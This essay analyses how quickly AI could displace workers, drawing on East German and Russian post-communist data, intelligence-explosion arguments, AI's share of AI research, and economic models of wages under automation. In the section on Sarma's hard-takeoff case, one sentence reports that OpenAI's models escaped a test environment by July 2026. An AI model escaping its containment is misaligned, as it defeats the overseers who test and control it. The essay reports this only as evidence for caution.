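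States' dependence on workers also seems an incomplete explanation of why they look after people. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom will never work again, because pensioners vote and nearly everyone expects to become one. States could support people replaced by AI for similar reasons, especially if almost every family included some. But workers still pay for most of those pensions, and no state has yet had to support a population in which hardly anyone worked.

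In his reply, Jedlička expects that the mere belief that superhuman AI is coming could cause upheaval before the AI arrives, much as a rumor of bankruptcy can start a run that ruins a healthy bank. He calls this a "social singularity". If he is right, people are less likely to lose their power little by little, but only because conflict would interrupt the process and end the gradual transition.

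The mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe is plausible, and nobody has refuted it. Their claim that the loss would be permanent is much harder to assess, because no economy has ever been able to do without people.

### Russia and East Germany

The argument that abrupt change is harmful rests on the opposite three premises: workers lose their jobs before they can learn new ones, governments have no time to organize help, and the losses come at once while the gains take years. The collapse of communism in Europe is a good test because several countries went through it at about the same time but received very different amounts of help.

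East Germany had one of the fastest economic collapses, with output in 1991 at only 68% of its 1989 level. *Life Satisfaction and Economic Conditions in East and West Germany* (Easterlin and Plagnol, 2008) uses a survey that began there in June 1990, a few months before unification. East Germans rated their life satisfaction at 6.59 out of 10 on average that year. A year later the average had fallen by 0.55 points, a very large drop for a whole population.

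The respondents had just left a police state, but their other answers suggest that neither dishonesty nor unusual cheerfulness at the end of the dictatorship affected the results much. They rated the availability of goods and the state of the environment at little more than 3 out of 10, and child care and work above 7, which matches what was bad and good about life in East Germany.

Over the next eight years, unemployment in the survey rose from about 11% to 19%, yet satisfaction stopped falling and rose by almost half a point, to 6.51 in 1999. Easterlin and Plagnol think money from West Germany probably explains the rise. Public transfers from the West equaled more than 40% of East German output, and a good part of them reached households as unemployment, health and old-age benefits. Public transfers made up over a third of household income. Inequality in income before transfers rose sharply,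 but once transfers were included it was only slightly higher than in 1990.

Russia had no rich partner to pay for its transition. Its output kept falling until 1998, when it was 56% of the 1989 level. Unemployment stayed lower than in East Germany, though it rose from about 5% in 1992 to about 13% in 1998. Many employers kept people on the payroll but paid them late or not at all. Long-running surveys of life satisfaction in Russia are rare, but Easterlin and Plagnol report one from Tambov, a region southeast of Moscow. The share of people there who said they were satisfied with their lives fell from 76% in 1981 to 25% in 1995, and the share who called themselves happy fell from 64% to 47%. Some of this decline may have happened in the 1980s, before the Soviet Union broke up.

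Many Russians also died early. Brainerd and Cutler report in *Autopsy on an Empire* that Russian men's life expectancy fell from 64.2 years in 1989 to 57.6 in 1994, and women's fell by 3.3 years. In East Germany, deaths rose only briefly around unification, and life expectancy then climbed toward the West German level.

Brainerd and Cutler tested six explanations for the increase in Russian deaths. Alcohol and the stress of expecting a bad future appeared to matter, although a large part of the increase remains unexplained. The study found little support for material hardship, worse health care or changes in diet, so poverty doesn't seem to have been the main cause. If fear of the future was partly to blame, the transfers may have helped East Germans as much by making their incomes predictable as by making them higher.

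Besides the transfers, East Germans got a stable currency and working courts, and they could move west for a job. Russians had very high inflation and a state that was falling apart. The comparison can't show how much of the gap was due to the money alone. But it counts against the idea that speed determines harm, because the faster collapse did less damage. East Germany lost about a third of its output in two years, while Russia lost 44% over nine.

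East Germany's transition still did some damage that money did not repair. Satisfaction with work, health and child care was lower there in 1999 than in 1990, while satisfaction with goods and the environment had risen a great deal. *Lost in transition* (Easterlin, 2009) found a similar pattern across Eastern Europe, where people became more satisfied with material living standards and less satisfied with work, health and family life. By 2005, average output was about 25% higher than in the early 1990s, but life satisfaction had typically only returned to its early-1990s level.

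The effects on individual East Germans also lasted for decades. *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* follows 355 people from Saxony who were 23 in 1996, by which time half had been unemployed. In all 16 surveys up to 2016, those who had never been unemployed were more satisfied than those who had been unemployed once, and those with repeated spells were the least satisfied. The differences remained at the end, when only 2% were out of work. Some of the gap may have existed beforehand, since unhappy or unhealthy people are more likely to lose jobs. Even so, the results suggest that the transfers did not fully compensate everyone.

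### Sarma's case for a hard takeoff

No historical case fits the remaining combination, an abrupt change that harms nobody. Sarma offers a theoretical one, claiming that a well-designed AI would cause less disruption in a hard takeoff than in a soft one. East Germany gives this idea some indirect support, because a competent, well-funded administration there limited the harm from a very sudden shock. A superhuman system might limit such harm far more effectively.

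His condition that the AI be well designed requires its goals to match human values and to stay the same while it repeatedly rewrites its own code. He cites three principles from the computer scientist Stuart Russell for matching the goals to human values. The machine should aim only to realize human values, begin uncertain about what they are, and learn about them by watching what people choose.

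The last of these is hard to reconcile with a takeoff that lasts hours. The system could read everything people have written, but it couldn't watch how they respond to a world that doesn't exist yet. Claims handlers, for example, may not know whether they would rather keep their jobs or receive the same income without them until they have tried both. A system that waited to find out would have to change the world slowly, however fast its intelligence grew. That is consistent with Sarma's distinction between the two rates, but it means a harmless hard takeoff would look gradual to the people living through it.

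Good design wouldn't remove every conflict either. Sarma gives the example of two people who each want at least one apple. They have no disagreement if there are two apples, but there may be no way to satisfy both if there is only one. AI could make many goods abundant, but some wants would still conflict. For example, a customer may want the cheapest possible insurance while the claims handler wants to keep the job of settling claims.

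A calculation with invented numbers shows how much rests on the design being right. Suppose that with a well-designed system a hard takeoff does 1 unit of harm and a soft one does 3, because clumsy early systems are at work for longer. With a badly designed system, a hard takeoff does 100 units of harm and a soft one does 20, because people have time to find and fix most of the flaws. If p is the probability that the design is right, the hard takeoff does less expected harm when

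p + 100(1 − p) < 3p + 20(1 − p),

which is true only if p is above about 0.976. A designer would have to be nearly 98% sure before choosing the faster path. Making a flawed hard takeoff less destructive would lower that figure, and making it fatal to everyone would raise it. OpenAI's models had already escaped from a test environment by July 2026, so that degree of confidence doesn't seem justified now.

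Sarma's argument is sound as a conditional, but it gives no reason to prefer speed to anyone who doubts that the condition holds.

### What depends on speed

An AI transition would probably resemble China's in one respect, since output would rise while jobs disappeared. China's output per person more than quadrupled, but after 22 years average satisfaction was still 0.44 points below its starting level. East Germany lost a third of its output and received money from outside, and after nine years satisfaction was only 0.08 points below its 1990 level. The two surveys used slightly different scales and the countries differed in many ways, but speed can't explain the contrast, because East Germany's shock was faster. Economic growth did not remove the need to get money and security to the people who had lost their jobs.

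The transfers could start quickly because West Germany already had unemployment, health and pension insurance, and East Germans joined it. China had tied benefits to the jobs it was eliminating, and it took about a decade to begin rebuilding those benefits. Speed matters most in countries that, like China, don't have a working system of support when the transition begins. A slow transition would give them time to build one, though Britain had sixty years and built very little. If a country already has such a system, an abrupt transition is less dangerous, provided that the country can tax the companies whose profits are growing.

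Speed also affects how many mistakes people can correct. A government that sees satisfaction falling among claims handlers in the third year of a ten-year transition can change its policy for bank clerks and accountants. If all three groups lose their jobs in the same year, it finds out too late to do so. This is the best reason to prefer a gradual transition when nobody knows which kinds of help will work.

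Financial support has not yet made any abrupt transition soft. If East German satisfaction rose steadily from 6.04 in 1991 to 6.51 in 1999, it averaged about 6.2 over the first five years, roughly 0.4 points below its level at the start of the transition. Nobody can know how satisfied East Germans would have been if their old state had survived. But judged by their own earlier ratings, the transition fails the five-year standard, despite transfers worth more than 40% of East German output.

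## How quickly AI could displace workers

How much time people have to adjust depends on how fast AI improves, how fast employers adopt it, and how fast jobs disappear. The same improvement in AI could displace workers slowly or quickly. Suppose that in 2027 software becomes good enough to settle insurance claims. Insurers might take until 2035 to trust it with their money, and then keep most of their claims handlers to check its decisions. Or one insurer might close its claims department in 2028, and competition might force the others to do the same within a year.

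Forecasts of sudden job loss tend to treat the three speeds as one. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, but *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that American layoffs stayed historically low in 2026, although AI improved a great deal. Amodei has since said that jobs can survive because, if AI does 90% of a job, everyone can work on the other 10%.

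### How fast AI improves

The fastest forecasts rely on the intelligence explosion that Good proposed in 1965. The argument needs three premises:

1. AI can do the work of AI researchers.
2. Better AI does this work faster.
3. Further improvements don't become harder to find so quickly that they cancel out the extra speed.

Suppose the first AI researchers take 12 months to build a successor that works twice as fast, and each later generation also doubles the speed. If every step takes the same amount of work, the next generations arrive after 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into two years. If each step takes twice as much work as the one before, a new generation arrives every 12 months. If each step takes three times as much, the gaps grow to 18 months and then 27. The first two premises hold in all three cases, so whether there is an explosion depends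 on the third premise.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expresses the same idea as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence. If AI supplies the effort and recalcitrance stays low, each gain in intelligence speeds up the next. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

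In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) considers such growth very unlikely. His first argument is that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often levels off, as world population growth did after a well-known 1960 model projected an infinite number of people by 2026.

His second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 new drugs that American regulators approved, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad adds that using AI researchers wouldn't help, because the problems themselves are harder.

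He also expects bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Physical limits are a likely source, since better hardware requires mines, factories and a lot of energy, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

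The last objection depends on how progress is measured. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Progress in chips continued for four decades despite the eighteen-fold fall in productivity, because the industry put far more people and money into research. A human researcher takes decades to raise and train, while a company can copy an AI researcher as often as its computers allow. Falling productivity therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, provided the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

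Bottlenecks are a better objection, because a million copies of an AI researcher would still have to wait for a chip factory to open. They make an intelligence explosion lasting days or weeks hard to believe, though a slower one is still possible.

This dispute matters less for workers, however, because Thorstad is arguing against the prospect of AI hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He grants that diminishing returns may not be a serious obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", which is enough to replace a claims handler.

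### How much AI speeds up AI research today

Newman, Khan and colleagues describe two views of AI's growing role in research in *When AI Builds AI*. Some observers see it as the beginning of full automation and a rapid acceleration, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Some evidence from 2026 supports each view.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI's share of the company's code had passed 80% by May. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI made 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind by September. But only 11.9% of requests to merge new code were fully autonomous, meaning that people gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the rest, people set the direction, corrected mistakes or rewrote central parts by hand.

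Writing code is also only part of research. Anthropic compares AI's progress to a career in which new employees fix a button reported as broken, more experienced ones find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. A system that designed its own successor would have to do all of this, and Anthropic still treats such a system as a future development.

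OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the work of writing code that runs finished models for users.

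The share has doubled in seven months. Yet Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's view that humans are "still central to AI development", even though some researchers use $23,000 worth of AI a day. If a project has ten consecutive tasks and agents have a 46% chance of completing each one, they will finish only about one project in 2,400 without help, which helps to explain why humans are still needed. Agents can retry failed tasks, so the true success rate is probably higher, but someone has to notice each failure first.

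Google DeepMind has made two statements about its progress that seem to conflict but can both be true. In October, Decrypt reported that the lab had found no significant speed-up in its own progress and that its internal measure of AI capability was rising at a steady rate. On November 29 its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was referring to AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much weaker claim than Good's. If the next improvement takes twice as much work as the last, and AI makes researchers twice as fast, then progress depends heavily on AI but doesn't accelerate.

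Judging by the public record of improvements to algorithms, work outside the companies hadn't appreciably accelerated by August either (*How much has discovery accelerated?*, 2026). This was puzzling because in January researchers had used a simple model to beat the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried, at trivial cost.

AI does much of the work of AI research, but there is little evidence that this has made progress accelerate. The effect could still become large within a few years, because the work left to people limits the overall speed. If AI does half of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research becomes twice as fast. At 90% it becomes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times, so most of the speed-up comes when the last few tasks are automated. Even then, other limits would remain. Huxiu points out that training a large model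 takes months and that new data centers take years to build.

### How fast employers adopt AI

Generative AI has spread at work about as fast as the personal computer did, and its overall use has grown faster than that of either the personal computer or the internet. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, bases this comparison on a survey of Americans and counts from each technology's first mass-market product. By late 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, nearly 40% of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. In the week before the survey, 23% of workers had used it for their jobs, and 9% had used it every working day.

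Workers can use AI without depending on it, though. Bick and his colleagues estimated that AI assisted with between 1% and 5% of all working hours and saved about 1.4% of all working hours. In a company with 100 full-time employees, the time saved would equal the work of one or two people, but it would be spread so thinly across the staff that the company could hardly lay anyone off. These figures are two years old and would be higher today, but the difference between use and dependence still matters.

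The best-known case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity and the internet did. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) groups them with others who see three gaps between what AI can do in a demonstration and what it does in the economy.

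In March 2026, two tests of the best models gave very different results. OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks that take a professional seven hours on average, drawn from 44 occupations. Expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a human's in 83% of comparisons. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that take several days, and the best system matched human quality on only 4.17% of them. Newer models have since replaced both systems, so the scores are out of date, but they show that an AI can do well at the separate tasks that make up a job long before it can do the whole job.

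Unreliability is another obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor found that nearly two years of rapid progress in capability brought only modest gains in reliability. If AI is right 99% of the time and nobody can tell which 1% is wrong, a person may have to check everything. If a claims handler needs 30 minutes to decide a claim and 20 minutes to check a decision by AI, using AI for every claim would save her only a third of her time.

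Organizations need time to adopt even a reliable AI system. Companies keep their data in old, incompatible systems, licensing rules restrict who may practice law or medicine, and nobody knows who is liable when AI makes an expensive mistake. Factories took more than 40 years to make full use of electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings. Narayanan also expects work to change rather than disappear. According to Lichtenberg, Narayanan compares a job to a sandwich in which the meat (the core tasks) shrinks while the bun (supervising and checking) grows.

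Tawil cites a survey in which academic economists expected AI to become much more capable by 2030 without dramatically changing the economy.

The strongest reply to the electricity precedent is that new companies can skip the changes old ones had to make. An insurer founded this year has no old computer systems to replace and no claims department to reorganize. If its costs are much lower, it can take customers from established insurers whether or not they are ready to adopt AI. Tawil notes that people who expect rapid displacement worry about this kind of competition. AI also differs from electric motors because employers can use it on their existing computers, and it can do some of its own installation, such as rewriting old software.

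The reply is most convincing for lightly regulated work that people already do on computers, such as marketing, translation or customer support. But a new insurer still needs a license, capital and customers who trust it, and regulators could require a human to sign off on every rejected claim. In hospitals and courts, the change seems more likely to take decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

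The argument from reliability explains why savings are small now, but it doesn't imply that they will grow slowly. In the example above, the insurer saves a third of the handler's time as long as she has to check every decision. If the software improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy, the insurer may need to check only a small sample, and the saving would jump to nearly all of her time.

### Why steady progress can cause sudden job loss

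The same kind of jump can occur when AI gets cheaper. Suppose that AI can do certain office jobs, but an hour's worth of work costs $320 in computing. If the cost halves every year, it falls to $160 after one year, $80 after two and $40 after three. In those three years it is never cheaper than a worker who earns less than $40 an hour. Then it passes every wage from $40 down to $25 in only eight months, since

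log₂(40/25) ≈ 0.68 years.

Someone who watches only employment sees few layoffs for three years and then a sudden wave of them in the fourth, even though nothing about the technology changes that year.

How quickly AI undercuts workers depends on how similar their jobs are. It takes eight months if the jobs are identical, but up to 4.7 years if the hardest job takes 16 times as much computing as the easiest. If AI's cost halves only every three years, even identical jobs take two years. Jobs in the real economy vary greatly, which should spread out the losses. But many claims handlers do nearly the same work for nearly the same pay, so losses within one occupation could still come close together.

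In this example AI replaces workers one at a time. Yet people mostly work in teams, and a team can outperform an AI that is better than any of its members. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model this situation. In their example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm needs both skills, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores, which punishes weakness in either one. A coder working alone has a competence of

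2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8.

A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI that scores 4 at both is more than twice as competent as any single member, but less competent than the team as a whole. Tests that compare AI with individual people can therefore make human jobs look more vulnerable than they are.

A firm also needs coordination, the ability to work together without losing information or pulling in different directions. Output per worker is

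L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1),

where L is competence, m is the number of workers, and c is their average score for coordination. The second factor represents the gains from dividing up the work, which level off as the firm grows. The third represents the losses from having more colleagues to coordinate with, which are smaller when c is higher. The coders and writers have a c of 0.75, so their best team has six members and produces about 13.8 units per person.

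Suppose the AI's coding and writing scores stay at 4 while its coordination improves. At a c of 0.80, the best all-AI firm produces about 12.2 units per agent. If an AI agent costs as much as the lowest wage people will accept, human teams are still more cost-effective, and all twelve specialists have jobs. When c reaches about 0.85, the AI firm matches the human teams, and every human-only firm closes. Better coordination alone thus raises AI productivity by about 13% and eliminates all twelve jobs.

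In another version of the example, people and AI work together in the same firm. The AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its skills at coding and writing rise from 3 toward 3.4. The firm replaces its specialists little by little, and the number it employs falls smoothly from 4.58 to zero. (The model allows fractions of a worker.)

The fifth proposition in *Organizing Intelligence* generalizes these two cases. It is about the most a firm can produce per worker with each possible mix of people and AI. If mixed firms can produce more per worker than the average of all-human and all-AI firms, people and AI work side by side, and improvements in AI displace people gradually. If mixed firms produce less than that average, people and AI work in separate firms, and displacement is sudden. Displacement can also change from gradual to sudden as AI improves, so that a slow rise in unemployment ends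 in a spike.

The proposition also shows how wages behave before a sudden collapse. When human and AI firms compete in the same market and both just break even, the human wage is

wage = cost of an AI agent × (human output / AI output).

Suppose an AI agent costs $20 an hour, a person in a human firm produces 10 units an hour, and nobody will work for less than $15.

| Output per AI agent | Human wage | Human employment |
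|---|---|---|
| 5 units | $40.00 | Full |
| 8 units | $25.00 | Full |
| 10 units | $20.00 | Full |
| 13 units | $15.38 | Full |
| 14 units | None | None |

Employment shows no sign of decline before it collapses, as Chace predicted, but wages fall by more than half beforehand. A government that wants early warning of sudden displacement should therefore watch pay in occupations where all-AI companies are starting to compete.

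Imas and colleagues stress that their model is not a forecast. The sudden fall in employment to zero depends on all workers being the same and on companies closing as soon as they become uncompetitive. If workers differ, one large collapse becomes many smaller ones. The model also relates employment to AI's ability, not to time, so a jump could take several years if long contracts, loyal customers or regulation keep human-staffed companies in business. The model does show that gradual improvement in AI does not guarantee gradual displacement.

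It also suggests that so little has happened so far because current AI is much better at individual tasks than at working with copies of itself. In 2025 experiments cited by Imas and colleagues, teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, and adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39% to 70% worse. In September 2026, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to agents working together. If Imas and colleagues are right, better teamwork among AI agents would threaten jobs more than another rise in test scores would.

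### Recessions

Employers don't always replace workers as soon as it would save money. Layoffs are expensive and unpleasant, and in good times a company can use the extra output. Lichtenberg cites the political writer Richard Hanania, who lists eight reasons managers might keep employees whose work AI can do. These include having people to boss around and to share the blame, and not wanting to feel like a bad person for cutting jobs.

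A recession weakens several of these reasons. When orders fall, the company has to cut costs anyway, and the manager can blame the economy. If sales later recover, the company can buy software instead of rehiring. Routine jobs in the United States, such as those of clerks, secretaries and machine operators, followed this pattern. The share of people holding them fell in the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and stayed down afterwards. The computers and machines that could do these jobs also improved between recessions, but much of the displacement did not happen until the next recession.

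Four recessions are a small sample, and each had other causes of job loss, such as the housing crash before 2008 and the pandemic in 2020. Still, the pattern is consistent enough that economists at Goldman Sachs expect AI to follow it. In October 2026 one of them, Joseph Briggs, estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of American workers during the transition. He found that automation displaces few workers while the economy is healthy and many more during slowdowns. His colleagues expect AI to affect jobs more after 2027, though they don't forecast a recession in 2027.

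The 9% estimate is a total, and the effect of the losses depends on how they are spread over time. If they came evenly over ten years, AI would displace 0.9% of workers a year. American employers already lay off about 1% of workers every month, so this would add less than a tenth to ordinary layoffs. But if two thirds of the losses came in a single recession lasting 18 months, AI would displace 4% of workers a year. That would add a third to ordinary layoffs, on top of those the recession would have caused, at a time when few companies were hiring.

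A long period without a recession could make the next one worse. Each year that AI improves and employers put off layoffs, more people hold jobs that AI could do more cheaply. Low layoffs in 2026 may mean that AI can't yet replace many workers, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or that employers haven't had a reason to replace them. Layoff figures alone can't show which explanation is right until the next downturn.

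## Whether large numbers of people would be left without work

AI would leave large numbers of people without work only if it took the jobs they could move to as well as the ones they lose. The argument that it will do so has three premises:

1. AI and robots will be able to do nearly every task that people do for pay.
2. They will do these tasks for less than a person can live on.
3. Demand for specifically human work will be too small to employ everyone.

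If all three are true, changing occupation won't help a claims handler who loses her job, because machines are cheaper in other occupations too. She can't live on a wage low enough to undercut them, and the few jobs that require a human have far more applicants than openings. But machines might be able to do everything and still cost more than people. Or they might be cheaper at everything, but customers might still prefer human nurses, waiters and teachers.

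In most economic models of full automation, wages fall until everyone has work, so these models predict very low pay rather than a lack of jobs. In practice, many people would rather live on savings, a spouse's income or public benefits than work for $2 an hour, so a collapse in wages would also leave many without work.

### The classic reply

Economists usually answer that cheaper production raises demand and creates jobs, which depends on customers spending the money they save. Suppose AI cuts the price of home insurance from $1,000 a year to $700. Every customer then has another $300 to spend, perhaps in restaurants, and the restaurants hire more cooks and waiters. Some of the money also goes to new kinds of products and work. Kording and Marinescu write in *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* that economists who take this view expect growth to continue much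 as it would have without AI, only slightly faster.

History supports those who expect new jobs to replace lost ones. Tawil notes that by 2018, 60% of jobs were in professions that had not existed in 1940. But Chace objects that the new jobs don't have to go to humans. If people spend an extra $300 on meals that robots cook and serve, the spending creates demand for robots.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) argues that new occupations may not always need people, because a new job is a new combination of old elementary tasks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task a person can.) A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, decides what the result should look like, writes a first version, reads what comes back and judges whether to try again. People did all of this long before the job existed. If machines can do every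 elementary task, they can also do any new job from the day it appears. The 60% figure is therefore good evidence only about machines that leave some elementary tasks to people.

### Comparative advantage

Another reply is that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything. It relies on comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used to explain why two countries gain from trade even when one of them is more productive in every industry.

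Suppose an insurer's AI agent can settle 100 claims or make 20 customer calls in an hour, while a human claims handler can settle 2 claims or make 4 calls. The agent is 50 times as productive at claims but only 5 times as productive at calls. If the handler spends an hour making calls, she saves the agent 12 minutes, in which it can settle 20 more claims. The insurer therefore gains by hiring her to make calls, even though the agent is better at those too.

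Her hour on the phone saves 12 minutes of the agent's time, so the insurer won't pay her more for that hour than those 12 minutes cost.

| Price of an hour of AI | Most the insurer would pay her for an hour |
|---|---|
| $200 | $40 |
| $100 | $20 |
| $50 | $10 |
| $5 | $1 |

Her comparative advantage is the same in every row. If she needs $15 an hour for food, rent and other necessities, she can live on her wage only in the top two rows. The principle guarantees that somebody can gain by hiring her at some wage above zero, but that wage could be a dollar an hour. Horses also still had a comparative advantage in some tasks after the tractor arrived, but farmers stopped keeping them once their work was worth less than their feed.

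A wage of $1 an hour would be enough to live on if it bought what $15 buys now. AI would probably make insurance, entertainment and legal advice much cheaper. Housing and energy might not become much cheaper, because AI companies also need land and electricity and could bid up their prices. An hour of AI work could also stay expensive for years if there were too few chips to meet demand. Wages for people who do the same work would then stay high too, however capable the AI became.

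### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh built a model to find out when wages would collapse. They rank elementary tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs. Walking over uneven ground, which people find easy, takes far more computing power than adding up numbers. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Machines and workers are equally productive at any task both can do.

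Workers earn more than machines as long as

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ),

where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. This condition means that there are more machines for each automated task than workers for each remaining one, which makes workers the scarcer of the two. With ten machines per worker, it holds until machines can do about 91% of tasks.

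One of Korinek and Suh's examples has ten machines per worker and tasks that are very hard to substitute for one another. Their formulas give the results below, where 1.0 is what a worker produces and earns without automation.

| Share of tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
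| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

At first, automation is very good for workers. Machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and the economy gets more of both. Once about 82% of tasks are automated, further automation crowds people into so few tasks that an extra worker adds little, and wages fall by 85% while output keeps growing. At 91%, some people go back to tasks that machines can do, and everyone earns what a machine earns. Wages can therefore fall this far even if machines are never able to do everything, because the tasks that only people can do become too few to keep wages up.

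More machines would delay the collapse. With 20 machines per worker, it comes when 95% of tasks are automated instead of 91%, and with 99 machines per worker, it comes at 99%. Automation also makes machines more profitable, so investors build more of them. Wages then depend on whether investment makes people scarcer relative to machines faster than automation reduces the tasks left to people.

If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, workers can stay ahead of automation indefinitely, but only if automation is slow enough. In the model's main numerical example, the stock of machines grows by 18% a year in the long run.

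| Yearly decline in the share of tasks left to people | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

No country's economy has ever kept up growth of 18% a year. If the stock of machines grew by only 4%, wages would collapse once the share of tasks left to people shrank by more than 4% a year.

If there is a limit to the complexity of human tasks, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse no matter how much people invest. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five, the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. In the 20-year version, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete. In the five-year version, they collapse after about three years. Another simulation has a burst of automation followed by a long tail of harder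 tasks. Wages collapse, then start to recover in about the ninth year, when investors have built enough machines to make workers scarce again. A claims handler who was 45 at the start would be 54 by then, so she would experience a hard Singularity even though economists might call the adjustment temporary.

A human brain can do only a finite amount of computation, which is a good reason to think there is a limit to how much computation human tasks require. Korinek and Suh point out that people might still refuse to let machines do some of these tasks, such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. The optimistic case that people will still have work therefore depends more on laws and public preferences than on any special power of the brain.

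Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. In one, a tenth of income goes to resources in fixed supply, such as minerals. Wages then peak after about ten years and fall to the level of machines after 25, even though there is no limit to the complexity of tasks. In the other, AI also does research, and its discoveries make every hour of work more productive, so wages can grow quickly even after a collapse. Both effects seem likely, but the model doesn't combine them.

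Workers in the main model are also interchangeable, so they all gain or lose together. When Korinek and Suh let skills vary, automation can split the workforce into a shrinking group of stars whose pay keeps rising and a growing majority who earn no more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. Average wages could then look healthy for years after most people had lost out.

### Pay set by the cost of a replacement

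Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. In this model, people still work and earn wages, but the cost of replacing them limits their pay.

The model divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs more and more of to keep growing, such as producing energy, moving goods and doing science. Growth doesn't depend on supplementary work, which in Restrepo's examples includes crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, because the number of people is fixed and the amount of this work has to keep rising. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

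This seems to conflict with comparative advantage, which suggests that people should specialize in what they are relatively best at and leave the rest to AI. Restrepo replies that Ricardo's example requires only one side to specialize. When one side is much larger, it produces both goods and its costs determine their relative prices. In the insurance example, a large enough supply of AI agents would settle all claims and make most calls, so a call by a person would earn only what a call by an agent costs.

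For bottleneck work, the wage is

wage = price of a unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker.

Suppose a unit of computing power costs $0.50. Replacing the claims handler for an hour takes 5 units if she settles claims at her desk and 50 if she visits flooded houses. She can earn $2.50 an hour at her desk or $25 on visits, so she should make visits. Her pay now depends on how much computing power she saves, rather than how much customers need her help.

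Supplementary work that AI leaves to people pays less than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, because companies would automate the work if it paid more. Restrepo expects such work to offer stable and familiar roles, but not rising wages.

The economy meanwhile keeps growing with its computing power, so workers' share of income falls toward zero. If AI had 99 times as much computing power as it would take to replace all workers, their wages could make up at most 1% of income. That point may be far off. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. Even on the lower estimate, eight billion brains would have about 80,000 times the capacity of those computers. But machines sometimes need less computation than people do. Korinek and Suh note that a computer needs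 only one operation for a sum that may take a brain the equivalent of billions.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If 1% of them moved to a zone without AI and worked exactly as they used to, they would produce what they produced before. If this were more than they earn outside the zone, moving them would raise the economy's output. A competitive economy would already have made any such move, so they must earn at least as much outside.

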